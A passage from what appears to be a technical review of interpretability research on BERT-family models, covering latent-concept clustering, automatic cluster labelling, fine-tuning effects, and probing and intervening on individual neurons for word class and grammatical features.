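Some of these numbers differ widely from those Dalvi and colleagues found for the last layer of cased BERT, where casing accounted for 23% of the clusters and WordNet for only 4%. Averaging over layers explains part of the gap, and the choice of words probably explains some of the rest. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis with words that occur only 2 to 10 times, which is how Dalvi and colleagues describe their own filter. The layer patterns stayed largely the same, but those for WordNet and LIWC shifted slightly, which Sajjad and colleagues attribute to the larger number of proper nouns among rare words. More names would also produce more casing matches, since over 98% of the clusters that match casing are named entities.

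The ranking of the categories depends on the sample even more than this suggests. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, clustered vectors from the same cased BERT on sentences from film reviews, with 600 clusters and a stricter threshold of 95%. Chunks came first with 27.3% of the clusters, followed by semantic tags (23.5%), CCG supertags (20.6%) and part-of-speech tags (17.6%), whereas in the news text chunks came close to last. The two studies differ in text, word selection and number of clusters, so it is hard to say which difference reversed the order. But both used the same model, so a ranking from one corpus is not enough to support a claim that word class dominates syntax in BERT.

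The multilingual models have more letter-sequence and suffix clusters than the other models. In XLM-R, 25% of clusters match a suffix, compared with 1% in cased BERT. Sajjad and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizers. A vocabulary shared by many languages contains many short pieces and fewer whole English words, so the tokenizer splits English text into smaller fragments. Words that share a fragment then start with similar vectors and end up in the same cluster, especially in the lower layers.

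This account is plausible, but no experiment has isolated the tokenizer's effect. The only number Sajjad and colleagues give for it is a modest difference, with mBERT's tokenizer producing 13% more pieces than cased BERT's on the same data. XLM-R also differs from BERT in its training text and procedure. Comparing two models that differ only in their tokenizers would settle the question.

XLM-R's match rate is 72.4% and BERT's is 47.2%, but many of the extra matches are strings such as "ace", which have no grammatical function. If the account is right, the higher rate doesn't mean that XLM-R has learned more linguistics. The multilingual models also lead on word class, however. In mBERT's best layer, 38.9% of clusters match a part-of-speech tag and 30% match a semantic tag, both well above uncased BERT. Uncased BERT leads on LIWC's psychological categories, with 186 matching clusters in its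 best layer against 65 in mBERT's.

Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task forces a model to learn more about language. Training on many languages is harder than training on one, and training on text without capital letters is harder than training on text with them, which would explain why uncased BERT matches more word classes and syntactic categories than cased BERT. But the models in each comparison also differ in other ways. A higher match doesn't imply better performance either, since XLNet has the lowest overall match of the seven models but outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks.

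### From the embedding layer to the last layer

In cased BERT, Dalvi and colleagues found that different categories peak at different depths:

| Category | Where most of the matching clusters are |
|---|---|
| Shared letter sequence | The embedding layer, with a steady decline afterwards |
| Suffix | The lower middle layers |
| WordNet and LIWC | The embedding and lower layers, with a decline after the middle |
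| Part-of-speech tags, semantic tags, chunks, CCG supertags | The middle and upper layers |
| Casing | Increasing towards the upper layers |
| First word of the sentence | The last layers only |

Clusters based on letter strings with no function, such as "ome", fade as soon as the layers begin to mix in context. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that suffix clusters last longer because suffixes carry grammatical information. The WordNet and LIWC clusters in the lower layers group words by general topic. Layer 1 has clusters for the body and for people in social roles, layer 2 has one for directions in space, and layer 3 has one for work.

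Sajjad and colleagues found broadly the same order in most of their seven models. Word class and syntax peak around layers 8 to 10, and syntax declines towards the final layers. They note that this agrees with earlier work in which probes predicted chunks and CCG supertags most accurately from layers 7 and 8.

Both papers plot each category as a fraction of its own maximum, so their curves show the layer where each category peaks but can't be used to compare how common different categories are within a layer. For example, "first word of the sentence" peaks in the last layers, but only 35 clusters in layer 12 match it, compared with 297 that match a part-of-speech tag.

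WordNet and LIWC give a word the same label in every sentence, so their decline in higher layers doesn't mean that BERT discards meaning there. In the embedding layer, all occurrences of "bank" have nearly the same vector, because only the position differs, so a cluster that collects them also has uniform lexicon labels. In higher layers, the river banks and the savings banks can separate. Each new cluster may be more coherent in meaning, but its lexicon labels are no more uniform than before. Part-of-speech tags have the opposite bias, because the tagger labels each occurrence in context. A cluster with every occurrence of "run" mixes nouns and verbs until the layers have separated them.

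Sajjad and colleagues give much the same explanation. So part of the progression from word meaning to grammar comes from the labels. The human annotation is consistent with this. In the last layer, WordNet matches fewer than 4% of the clusters, but annotators still gave 152 semantic labels.

Dalvi and colleagues were surprised to find no cluster of first words in the embedding layer, since BERT adds a position vector to every token there. A likely reason is that a token's identity affects the distances between vectors more than its position does, so Ward's method groups tokens by identity. Clustering reveals only the largest differences in a layer. A probe trained on the same vectors might recover position easily, so a missing cluster doesn't prove that the information is absent.

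The models differ most in the last layers. In XLNet and mBERT, matches with word class and syntax drop sharply at the end, while BERT keeps most of them. The usual explanation for the drop is that the last layers specialise in predicting words, which is the training task, and form groups that serve this task but have no name in linguistics. In RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix clusters decline from the start instead of peaking in the lower-middle layers, and first-word clusters increase with every layer until the last few. ALBERT varies much less from layer to layer, which makes sense for a model that applies the same parameters 12 times.

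### Clusters that a language model names

Automatic tagging can only assign categories already in the tag set. A large language model can propose new names, as human annotators do, but for far more clusters. Mousi (2023), in *Can LLMs facilitate interpretation of pre-trained language models?*, used ChatGPT for this task and released 39,000 labelled concepts, compared with the 279 clusters that people had annotated. The labels can be finer than standard tags, for example separating adverbs of time, manner and place, which share one part-of-speech tag.

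Mousi also had people judge ChatGPT's labels and compare them with the human ones, and concluded that ChatGPT's are accurate and richer in meaning. A richer label isn't necessarily better, because "names", "surnames" and "surnames of athletes" may all be true of one cluster, and people can reasonably differ on how specific a label should be.

*Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* uses a language model to explain single predictions. Its PlausiFyer component gives the model a word in its sentence, together with the words of the matching cluster, and prompts it for the most prominent relation among them. The human annotators could mark a cluster as meaningless or give it several labels, but a prompt like this tends to produce one relation for every cluster. The model will probably name a relation even for a leftover cluster, and reduce "German, footballer, first name, start of sentence"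 to one or two of its parts. As with the human annotators, a control with randomly assembled groups of words would show how often the model labels meaningless clusters.

Researchers have also combined clustering with automatic naming beyond BERT's word vectors. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* lists LLooM, a 2024 tool that clusters passage embeddings to extract readable concepts from a set of texts. Researchers applied the same approach to models of programming code in 2025, and a 2026 paper replaced the clustering algorithm.

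### Clustering more text

Ward's method needs so much memory that these studies can cluster only about 250,000 tokens per layer. K-means needs far less, because it stores only the tokens and the cluster centres. For their part-of-speech data, Hawasly and colleagues needed 450 GB of memory and almost 14 hours to cluster 245,000 tokens with Ward's method. K-means clustered 906,000 tokens in about 9 hours with less than 14 GB.

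They tested the effect of the extra text on the last layer of three BERT models, each fine-tuned for one kind of tag, with the 95% threshold and the coverage measure described earlier. With K-means in both cases and 600 clusters throughout, the results were:

| Tags | Matching clusters, sample | Matching clusters, full data | Coverage, sample | Coverage, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 60.2% | 68.3% | 60.0% | 75.5% |
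| Semantic | 58.8% | 68.0% | 59.7% | 67.2% |
| CCG | 70.5% | 76.8% | 23.6% | 25.9% |

The samples have between 220,000 and 250,000 tokens, and the full datasets have between 800,000 and 925,000. Both measures improve on the full datasets for all three kinds of tag, even though the average cluster is three to four times larger and large clusters are harder to keep uniform. Coverage stays low for CCG partly because 600 clusters can match at most 600 of the 1,272 supertags.

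Hawasly and colleagues also tried to improve Ward's method with the Leaders algorithm, which passes through the data once and merges every token that lies within a set distance of an earlier one. Ward's method then clusters only the averages of these small groups. Using the full data this way worked better than running Ward's method on a sample. For CCG supertags, it also beat K-means by about 4 percentage points in layer 10 and 3 in layer 11. They think this may be because CCG categories form a hierarchy. However, the algorithm saves no memory and took longer than Ward's method on a sample.

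Some of the improvement from using more data may come from adding words that the sample lacked. In a test on Llama-2, a model that predicts the next word, Hawasly and colleagues removed words that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times. This halved the data, and coverage of part-of-speech tags in layer 20 fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. The earlier BERT studies also filtered words by frequency, so they may have missed categories made up of very common words.

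K-means has drawbacks too. It doesn't build a tree, so it can't show hierarchies like the one that placed percentages and sums of money as sibling clusters under decimal numbers. It also produces compact, roughly round clusters, whereas Dalvi and colleagues found that theirs were irregular in shape. If BERT's concepts do have irregular shapes, K-means will split some of them, even if its clusters match the tags well.

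The computational savings make it practical to study phrases. Hawasly and colleagues clustered the vectors of a BERT model fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, then counted the phrases of two to five words in the clusters. K-means found considerably more phrases than Ward's method, and its clusters included some of positive expressions and some of negative ones. They call this result preliminary. If Ward's method was given only a sample of the words, as in the other comparisons, many phrases would have been missing words before clustering.

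### Clusters after fine-tuning

Most people who use BERT fine-tune it, which means they train it further on labelled examples of one task. Durrani and colleagues studied how fine-tuning changes the clusters in cased BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT. The three tasks were classifying the sentiment of film reviews, detecting hate speech, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). For each task, they compared the clusters of the original and fine-tuned models layer by layer, using the same text for both.

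After fine-tuning, many of the original clusters remain in the lower layers but almost none in the upper layers. Even in BERT's embedding layer, only 52% of clusters have a counterpart after fine-tuning on sentiment. In ALBERT, the overlap disappears after the first two or three layers. Its layers share parameters, so fine-tuning can't change the upper layers without also changing the lower ones.

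After BERT is fine-tuned on sentiment, clusters that match word classes are found mainly in the lower and middle layers. In the original BERT they occur throughout the layers and make up as much as 23% of a layer's clusters. After sentiment training, they make up less than 5% of the clusters in the final layers. When Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on part-of-speech tagging instead, that share rose to about 84%. Fine-tuning therefore reorganises the upper layers around the distinctions that are useful for the new task, and sentiment classification doesn't require distinguishing singular from plural nouns.

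Fine-tuning often replaces the old clusters with ones specific to a task label. Durrani and colleagues call a cluster positive or negative if at least 95% of its tokens come from sentences with that label, and neutral otherwise. The original models have only neutral clusters. After fine-tuning, negative clusters dominate the last two layers of BERT, while in ALBERT positive clusters are more frequent and non-neutral clusters appear from layer 3 onwards. The hate-speech models develop toxic clusters, including a group of racial slurs in layer 10 of BERT.

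A negative cluster can contain words that are not themselves negative. Attention can copy the sentiment of the whole sentence into each token at every layer, so by the last layers "film" in a hostile review may sit near "dull" for that reason alone. Durrani and colleagues also clustered the same sentences they had trained the models on. A model can partly memorise the labels of its training sentences, so the clusters may separate less cleanly on new reviews.

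The natural language inference models developed no such clusters. Whether one sentence follows from another depends on how the two relate, and hardly any word is specific to one answer. Durrani and colleagues suspect that a method limited to single words can't find the relevant units.

To test whether the models depend on the words in these clusters, they put one word at a time in front of a sentence and checked whether the prediction changed. A cluster of 30 words and a set of 200 sentences, for example, give 6,000 altered sentences, and the flipping rate is the share of them that receive the opposite label. These are the averages for the five most effective last-layer clusters of each kind:

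| Model | Positive to negative | Negative to positive | Non-toxic to toxic | Toxic to non-toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 43.4% | 44.7% | 59.3% | 8.9% |
| XLM-R | 43.0% | 33.7% | 38.9% | 9.6% |
| ALBERT | 77.2% | 70.9% | 91.5% | 0.0% |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that the models are fragile and rely heavily on trigger words. This is convincing for sentiment, since adding one word to the front of a review shouldn't reverse the prediction so often. The hate-speech result is harder to judge, because putting a slur in front of a harmless sentence may well make it offensive, in which case "toxic" is the correct label. Adding a harmless word doesn't make an abusive sentence acceptable, which would explain the low rates of change from toxic to non-toxic.

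The experiment also changes the input, not the clusters. It shows that these words influence the prediction, but the model could be using any part of its vectors to respond to them. A comparison with equally negative words from outside the clusters would show whether knowing a word's cluster helps predict its effect beyond knowing that the word is negative.

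## Neurons that predict word class and grammar

Clustering compares whole vectors, so it can't show whether separating nouns from verbs takes all 768 hidden dimensions of a BERT layer or only a few. Researchers study this by training a probe to predict a word's tag and then identifying the hidden dimensions, or neurons, it relies on.

### How a linear probe ranks dimensions

The method comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), which used it on translation and language models older than BERT. Durrani and colleagues then applied it to BERT. They joined the 13 vectors of each word into one list of 9,984 numbers and trained a logistic regression classifier on it. The classifier has one weight per dimension for each tag. If *z* is the word's list of numbers and *θ*ₜ the list of weights for tag *t*, the probability of the tag is

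P(*t* | *z*) = exp(*θ*ₜ · *z*) / Σ exp(*θ*ₛ · *z*)

where the sum runs over all tags *s*. Training looks for the weights that minimise the loss

L(*θ*) = −Σ log P(correct tag | *z*) + λ₁ Σ |*θ*| + λ₂ Σ *θ*²

The first term is small when the probe gives the correct tags a high probability. The other two terms, together called elastic-net regularisation, penalise large weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of each penalty.

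The two penalties have different effects. Suppose that two dimensions always have the same value and that the probe needs a total weight of 1 on them. It can use the weights (1, 0) or (0.5, 0.5). The absolute values add up to 1 either way, but the squares add up to 1 for (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5). The squared penalty therefore favours sharing weight among dimensions that carry the same information. The absolute penalty is the same for both choices, but it shrinks small weights as strongly as large ones and so drives the weights of nearly useless dimensions to zero. Durrani and colleagues wanted both effects because a property may depend on one dimension or on a group.

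To rank the dimensions, the algorithm sorts them by absolute weight for each tag. It then selects the top dimensions for each tag that together hold a small share of the total weight, and raises that share until the combined list reaches the desired length.

A large weight doesn't always mean that a dimension is important. Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, point out that weights also depend on how much each dimension varies, on correlations between dimensions and on the regularisation. For example, one dimension might range from 0 to 10 with a weight of 0.1, and another from 0 to 1 with a weight of 1. Both can change a tag's score by 1, but ranking by weight places the second far ahead.

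The values of λ₁ and λ₂ come from a search that gives each pair the score

S = 0.5 × (A_top − A_bottom) − 0.5 × (A_free − A_reg)

A_top and A_bottom are the probe's accuracies when it keeps only the top or bottom 20% of dimensions. A_free and A_reg are its accuracies with all dimensions, first without regularisation and then with the λ values under test. A good pair of λ values puts A_top well above A_bottom and keeps A_reg from falling far below A_free.

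### How many dimensions each task needs

To find a minimal set, Durrani and colleagues first trained a probe on all 9,984 dimensions. They then retrained it on the highest-ranked ones, adding 1% of the dimensions at a time, until its accuracy came within 0.5 percentage points of the full probe's.

| Task | Number of tags | Dimensions needed | Accuracy, all | Accuracy, selected | Selectivity, all | Selectivity, selected |
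|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tags | 44 | 400 (4%) | 96.0% | 95.9% | 14.5 | 31.7 |
| Semantic tags | 73 | 400 (4%) | 92.1% | 92.1% | 5.8 | 27.2 |
| Chunks | 22 | 1,000 (10%) | 95.0% | 95.0% | 16.3 | 29.2 |
| CCG supertags | 1,272 | 1,500 (15%) | 92.2% | 92.4% | 7.3 | 15.1 |

Durrani and colleagues conclude that word class and word meaning occupy fewer dimensions than syntax. The number of tags can't be the whole reason for this difference, since chunking has the fewest tags and still needs 1,000 dimensions.

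The figure for CCG supertags is tentative because it depends on the threshold. In a second run with a looser threshold of 2 points, 698 dimensions gave 91.7% accuracy on the test data, 0.4 points below the full probe. By that measure, CCG needs fewer than twice as many dimensions as part-of-speech tagging. The search also selected a λ₁ of 0.001 for part-of-speech tags and 0.00001 for CCG supertags, so regularisation did much less to concentrate the CCG probe's weights on a few dimensions.

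Selectivity measures how well a probe could have done by memorising words. In the control task, each word type has the same random tag in every sentence, so "river" might always be a verb and "eat" always an adjective. The random tags are about as frequent as the real ones. Because they have no linguistic connection to the words, a probe can learn them only by memorising which tag each word has. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

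With all dimensions, the part-of-speech probe has a selectivity of 14.5, which means that it also predicts 82% of the random tags. With the 400 selected dimensions, it still predicts 64% of them. Durrani and colleagues take the higher selectivity of the small sets as a sign that they chose the right dimensions. But a probe with fewer inputs can memorise less whichever dimensions it uses, and 64% is still a lot. Some of the 400 dimensions may help the probe identify common words and recall their usual tags, rather than represent word class.

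### Top, random and bottom dimensions

To check the rankings, Durrani and colleagues kept 20% of the dimensions at test time and set the others to zero, without retraining the probe. The accuracies for BERT were:

| Dimensions kept | Part of speech | Semantic tags | Chunks | CCG supertags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 96.0% | 92.1% | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| Top 20% | 90.2% | 84.3% | 89.0% | 75.1% |
| Random 20% | 28.5% | 64.3% | 75.8% | 71.1% |
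| Bottom 20% | 16.9% | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% |

The gap between top and bottom dimensions is partly by design, because λ₁ and λ₂ were selected to make it large. Comparing tasks is more informative. The top dimensions beat random ones by 62 points on part-of-speech tags but by only 4 on CCG supertags. Durrani and colleagues attribute this difference to the complexity of the CCG task, which uses syntactic information spread so widely through the network that a random fifth of the dimensions contains a good part of it. The CCG probe's weak regularisation would also reduce the gap, since a probe that spreads its weights widely loses less when only a random selection of dimensions is kept. Neither explanation accounts for semantic tags, which need only 400 dimensions and have the same λ values as part-of-speech tags. Random dimensions still reach 64% on them. Guessing the most frequent tags may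 account for part of the scores from random dimensions.

The bottom dimensions can score low and still carry information about word class. The probe had given them small weights because other dimensions were more useful, and the test kept those weights fixed. In *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021) selected the top and bottom 5% of BERT's dimensions, about 500 each, and retrained the probe on each selection. It predicted part-of-speech tags with 96.0% accuracy from the top 5% and 94.9% from the bottom 5%.

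A minimal set of 400 dimensions is enough to predict word class, but a set from the other end of the ranking does almost as well. The information is highly redundant, so the minimal set is one of many that would work rather than the only place where BERT stores word class.

### Focused and spread-out tags

Because the ranking works tag by tag, Durrani and colleagues could also count how many dimensions each tag contributes to the list. Interjections and the word "to" contribute few, while plural proper nouns contribute many. Among semantic tags, comparisons such as "as tall as you" contribute fewer than organisations. In chunking, particles inside a phrase contribute few dimensions and the beginnings of verb phrases contribute many. Durrani and colleagues suggest that function words and unambiguous words need fewer dimensions because the probe can identify them without context.

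That seems right for "to", which has its own part-of-speech tag, so the probe only has to detect one word. The dimensions found for a "focused" tag like this may therefore identify a word rather than a grammatical category. Interjections are rare in the news text the probe was trained on, so giving weight to them does little to improve its overall accuracy. Rarity can't be the general explanation, though, because plural proper nouns are rare too.

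These counts depend on details of the algorithm. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, found that the original version gives every tag the same number of places in the ranking. If ten dimensions matter for tag A and two for tag B, the top ten places go to five dimensions for each tag, so three useless dimensions rank above five useful ones. They replaced the algorithm with a simpler one that sorts dimensions by average absolute weight over all tags. Durrani and colleagues report different counts for different tags, so their version can't have divided the places quite equally, but it's hard to tell how much of the pattern comes from the algorithm.

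The selected dimensions come from every layer of BERT, but their distribution varies somewhat by task. Layers 4 to 7 contribute most for semantic tags, the middle and higher layers for chunks, and the last layers for CCG supertags. Individual tags can also depend on particular layers. The dimensions for adjectives and places are mostly in the embedding layer, and those for foreign words are mostly in the last layer.

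This order roughly agrees with the one found by clustering, except that syntax clusters become rarer towards the last layers. Durrani and colleagues argue that one probe trained on all layers distinguishes them more clearly than a separate probe per layer, because separate probes often reach almost the same accuracy on neighbouring layers, while a joint probe has to select between them. But each block in BERT adds its output to its input vector, so the same information can occur in the same dimension of several layers, and a slight advantage may then determine which layer the joint probe selects.

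XLNet, which is the same size as BERT, also needs about 400 dimensions for part-of-speech tags, but most of its selected dimensions serve only one tag each, whereas many of BERT's serve several. Durrani and colleagues therefore describe BERT as the most distributed of their four models. The test with zeroed dimensions supports this for semantic tags and chunks, where BERT's bottom 20% do much better than XLNet's, but not for part-of-speech tags, where BERT's reach 17% and XLNet's 45%. A dimension that helps to predict several tags isn't necessarily polysemantic, because the tags may have something in common. For instance, a dimension for plurality would help to predict both plural nouns and plural proper nouns.

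### Nineteen dimensions for a group of names

The word classes and semantic tags in these experiments are broad. Dalvi and colleagues used their BERT ConceptNet dataset to test a much narrower concept, Muslim names. They trained a probe to distinguish the concept's 2,748 instances from an equal number of random tokens without the label, then looked for the smallest set of dimensions the probe needed. It needed 19, compared with 74 for the semantic tag for persons. They conclude that narrow concepts make it possible to find specialised neurons, which could help to control a model or remove biases from it.

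The comparison between the two numbers is weak because the tasks differ in more than the breadth of the concept. The 19 dimensions come from a balanced choice between two classes, while the person tag comes from a standard corpus with 73 semantic tags and about 37,000 training sentences. The second class also consists of random tokens, which are easy to distinguish from names, so a probe that only detected names, or names that are unusual in English text, could score well without separating Muslim names from others. Using other people's names as the second class would be a better test. The dataset also relies on BERT's own vectors, which makes the group easier to separate. Dalvi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it doesn't establish that BERT has neurons reserved for this group.

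### Choosing dimensions with a Gaussian probe

Ranking dimensions by weight evaluates each one by its role in a probe that also uses all the others. A more direct method is to measure how well a small set of dimensions predicts a feature on its own, but there are too many possible sets to test them all. A greedy search tests fewer by picking the best single dimension, then the best one to add to it, and so on. But choosing 50 out of 768 dimensions this way still requires about 37,000 comparisons, and most probes must be retrained for each one.

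Torroba Hennigen and colleagues avoid the retraining with a probe based on Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions. For each value of a grammatical feature, such as past or present for tense, the probe stores the mean and covariance of the vectors for words with that value. The covariance measures how much each dimension varies and how the dimensions vary together. The probe then uses the means and covariances to compute how likely each value is for a new word.

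For example, a dimension's values might average 0 for present-tense verbs and 2 for past-tense verbs, with a standard deviation of 1 for each tense. A verb with the value 1.5 is then 0.5 from the past mean and 1.5 from the present mean. The past-tense density at that value is exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) ≈ 2.7 times the present-tense density, so if the two tenses are equally common, the probability of past tense is 2.7/3.7, or about 73%.

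To test a probe that uses only dimensions 3 and 17, for example, researchers take just the entries for those two dimensions from the stored means and covariances. They can therefore evaluate any set of dimensions after a single round of training. At each step, the search adds the dimension that most improves the probabilities the probe gives to the correct values in held-out text.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used this method on 36 languages and compared the last layer of multilingual BERT with fastText, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. They measured how much of the uncertainty about a feature the selected dimensions remove, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prefer this measure to accuracy, which can be misleading. In Latin, the probe was right slightly more than 65% of the time, but always guessing the most frequent value would have done as well, and the share of uncertainty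 removed was close to zero.

On average, about 35 of BERT's 768 dimensions hold most of the information the probe can find about a feature, compared with about 10 of fastText's 300. As a share of the vector, the difference is smaller, at 4.6% for BERT and 3.3% for fastText. With only two dimensions, fastText scores 0.31 on the information measure, about twice as much as BERT, but with 50 dimensions it scores only 0.05 higher. Two of BERT's dimensions are enough to separate most past-tense verbs from present-tense verbs in English.

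The 35 is an average over all features and languages. For each feature, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report how much information 2, 10 and 50 dimensions provide, not how many dimensions the feature needs. Across features, the information from BERT increases substantially from 2 to 10 dimensions and again from 10 to 50, while the information from fastText increases little after 10. With 50 dimensions, fastText provides more information about most features, but BERT provides more about animacy, gender and number. BERT also concentrates the information in fewer dimensions than fastText does in the Indic languages. For both models, 50 dimensions predict the features about as accurately as the full vector.

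These results can't be compared directly with the 400 dimensions for part-of-speech tags. The Gaussian probe uses a single layer to distinguish the values of one feature, often just two or three, whereas the linear probe can use all layers to distinguish 44 tags.

The Gaussian assumption causes problems because the values in many dimensions are probably not bell-shaped, as Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimates of information start to fall after a certain number of dimensions, even though adding a dimension can't reduce the actual information. They therefore report the highest estimate for any subset chosen so far, as a lower bound. A dimension that is informative but has an unusual distribution may never be selected.

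### Separating the probe from the ranking

Both methods judge a ranking by how well a probe performs with the top dimensions, and they use the same probe that produced the ranking. Antverg and Belinkov object that this confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, because a good probe may score well with badly chosen dimensions and a poor probe may score badly with the best ones.

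They separated the two by giving each probe the other's ranking. They added Probeless, a ranking method that needs no probe. For each value of a feature, it averages the vectors of the words with that value, then ranks dimensions by how much the averages differ. If the average is (1, 4, 0) for past-tense verbs and (1, 1, 2) for present-tense verbs, the differences are 0, 3 and 2, so the second dimension ranks first. They also tested each probe with a random ranking and with every ranking reversed. The experiments covered 156 combinations of nine languages, 13 features and layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT.

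In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random one and every reversed ranking did worse than random, as expected. In the others, the choice of probe affected performance more than the ranking did. One probe, sometimes the Gaussian and sometimes the linear, did better with random or even reversed rankings than the other did with its own ranking. A researcher who tested each probe only with its own ranking would wrongly attribute the difference to the choice of dimensions.

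Some of the Gaussian probe's success comes from memorisation, since its selectivity was lower than the linear probe's. It did surprisingly well on most of the combinations for part of speech, where the data contain many pronouns, determiners and other function words that a probe can memorise. It fails where few informative dimensions have a bell-shaped distribution, and is sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most frequent value.

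The rankings are still informative. With any given probe, a ranking generally did better in its proper order than in reverse. The linear probe did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own when it could use only a few dimensions, but its own ranking was better for larger sets. The three methods' top 100 dimensions also overlap more than expected by chance. Probeless finds considerable overlap between languages. In layer 7, its top 100 dimensions for grammatical number in Spanish and in French have 70 in common, while two random selections would share 13.

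Later work has tried to improve the probe. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) introduces a probe that trains on randomly drawn sets of dimensions so that it can then work with any set. The training also adjusts each dimension's probability of being drawn. In tests on random sets of BERT's dimensions, the better of two versions of this probe recovered more information than the linear probe in at least 98% of the experiments at every set size. It recovered more than the Gaussian probe in 50% of the experiments with 10 dimensions, 70% with 100 and 99% with 250. The Gaussian probe thus remains competitive for small sets, as Antverg and Belinkov also found. Because the sets were random, these tests don't show which method chooses the best dimensions. *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (2022) uses the latent-variable probe to study grammar in multilingual models.

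### Whether BERT uses the dimensions

Even a perfect ranking would only identify dimensions that a probe can use to predict a feature. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the top-ranked dimensions inside the model and let the remaining layers predict the word. If a change meant to affect tense turns "makes" into "made", it has worked, because only the tense of the verb differs. If the output is "prepared", the change has also damaged other information.

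In multilingual BERT, researchers could set about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 to zero, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the predictions. When errors appeared, the model mostly predicted common words such as "and", and later meaningless punctuation. This fits the redundancy that researchers found with probes, since the remaining dimensions still hold most of the information. To erase a feature more thoroughly, researchers remove whole directions instead.

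Shifting the dimensions towards another value worked much better. To change a word from value *a* to value *b*, Antverg and Belinkov added a multiple of the difference between the two averages to each selected dimension:

new value = old value + α × (average for *b* − average for *a*)

The factor α is 8 for the top dimension and decreases to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 dimensions produced the same word with the other gender in 37% of cases and other errors in 12%, for a total error rate of 49%. Zeroing the same 50 dimensions produced no gender changes and an error rate of 1%.

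They also repeated the experiment on BERT-base-cased with English text. The percentages below are the share of predictions with the right word and the changed feature, with the number of shifted dimensions in brackets. Shifting more than that number brought little or no improvement.

| Feature and layer | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense, layer 2 | 49% (60) | 44% (70) | 47% (20) |
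| Tense, layer 7 | 55% (70) | 43% (40) | 50% (20) |
| Tense, layer 12 | 59% (40) | 55% (70) | 55% (30) |
| Number, layer 2 | 9% (80) | 7% (80) | 9% (40) |
| Number, layer 7 | 14% (90) | 15% (90) | 17% (60) |
| Number, layer 12 | 17% (110) | 8% (60) | 22% (90) |

Altering twenty dimensions of one layer is enough to change the tense in about half of BERT's predictions, which is strong evidence that BERT uses those dimensions for tense. Grammatical number is much harder to change, although probes predict it well.

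Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless is better at selecting the dimensions that the model uses, even though it usually came last in the probing tests. But their intervention favours Probeless, because the size of each shift depends on the difference between the averages, and Probeless selects the dimensions where this difference is largest. It therefore moves the vector further than the other rankings with the same number of dimensions. Its higher rate of unrelated errors is consistent with this. A fairer comparison would move the vector by the same total distance for every ranking. The factor of 8 may also push the top dimensions well beyond their usual range, where the later layers might not respond as they do to ordinary text.

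The Gaussian ranking beat the linear ranking in probing tests that used few dimensions, but usually lost to it in interventions on multilingual BERT. The dimensions that predict a feature well overlap with those the model uses, but they aren't the same.

### After fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can change which dimensions carry grammatical information. Durrani and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet on six GLUE tasks and ranked the dimensions again. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the top dimensions for grammar shifted from the higher to the lower layers. The shift was especially clear for chunking after RoBERTa was fine-tuned to classify sentiment and XLNet to judge whether a sentence answers a question. In BERT, their distribution across layers hardly changed.

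Separate probes for each layer gave similar results. BERT kept its information about word class and chunks up to about layer 9 on most tasks. In RoBERTa and XLNet, probe accuracy began to fall around layer 5, eventually by more than 35% and 70% respectively.

The retrained probes for the top and bottom 5% of dimensions show how much redundancy was left. The figures are accuracies for part-of-speech tags, with the top dimensions before the slash and the bottom ones after it:

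| Fine-tuning task | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 / 94.9 | 96.7 / 95.3 | 96.5 / 91.2 |
| Sentiment (SST) | 95.9 / 94.2 | 95.6 / 60.4 | 95.0 / 35.2 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 96.0 / 94.6 | 95.8 / 84.3 | 94.7 / 10.3 |
| Inference, large dataset (MNLI) | 95.8 / 93.9 | 95.4 / 84.8 | 94.9 / 41.1 |
| Inference, small dataset (RTE) | 95.9 / 94.8 | 95.6 / 90.4 | 95.2 / 87.9 |
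| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 95.9 / 94.6 | 95.6 / 91.9 | 95.2 / 78.8 |
| Similarity (STS) | 95.9 / 94.6 | 95.7 / 85.9 | 95.1 / 88.1 |

Dimensions in the lower layers could rise in the ranking without changing, if the upper layers lose information that the lower layers had all along. Durrani and colleagues instead describe the dimensions as relocated to the lower layers. The accuracies fit the first explanation, because the top-ranked dimensions are almost as good as before, while in RoBERTa and XLNet the bottom-ranked ones become much worse.

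After BERT is fine-tuned on sentiment, few clusters in its final layers match a word class, but a probe can still find word class in smaller differences between vectors or in other layers.

In the layer-by-layer tests, the higher layers kept grammatical information after fine-tuning on similarity, paraphrase and the small inference dataset, but lost it after fine-tuning on sentiment, question answering and the large inference dataset. Durrani and colleagues infer that linguistic information matters more for the first three tasks. But those three have only a few thousand training examples each, while the others have tens or hundreds of thousands, so longer training may have changed the models more. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples for each task would distinguish the two explanations.

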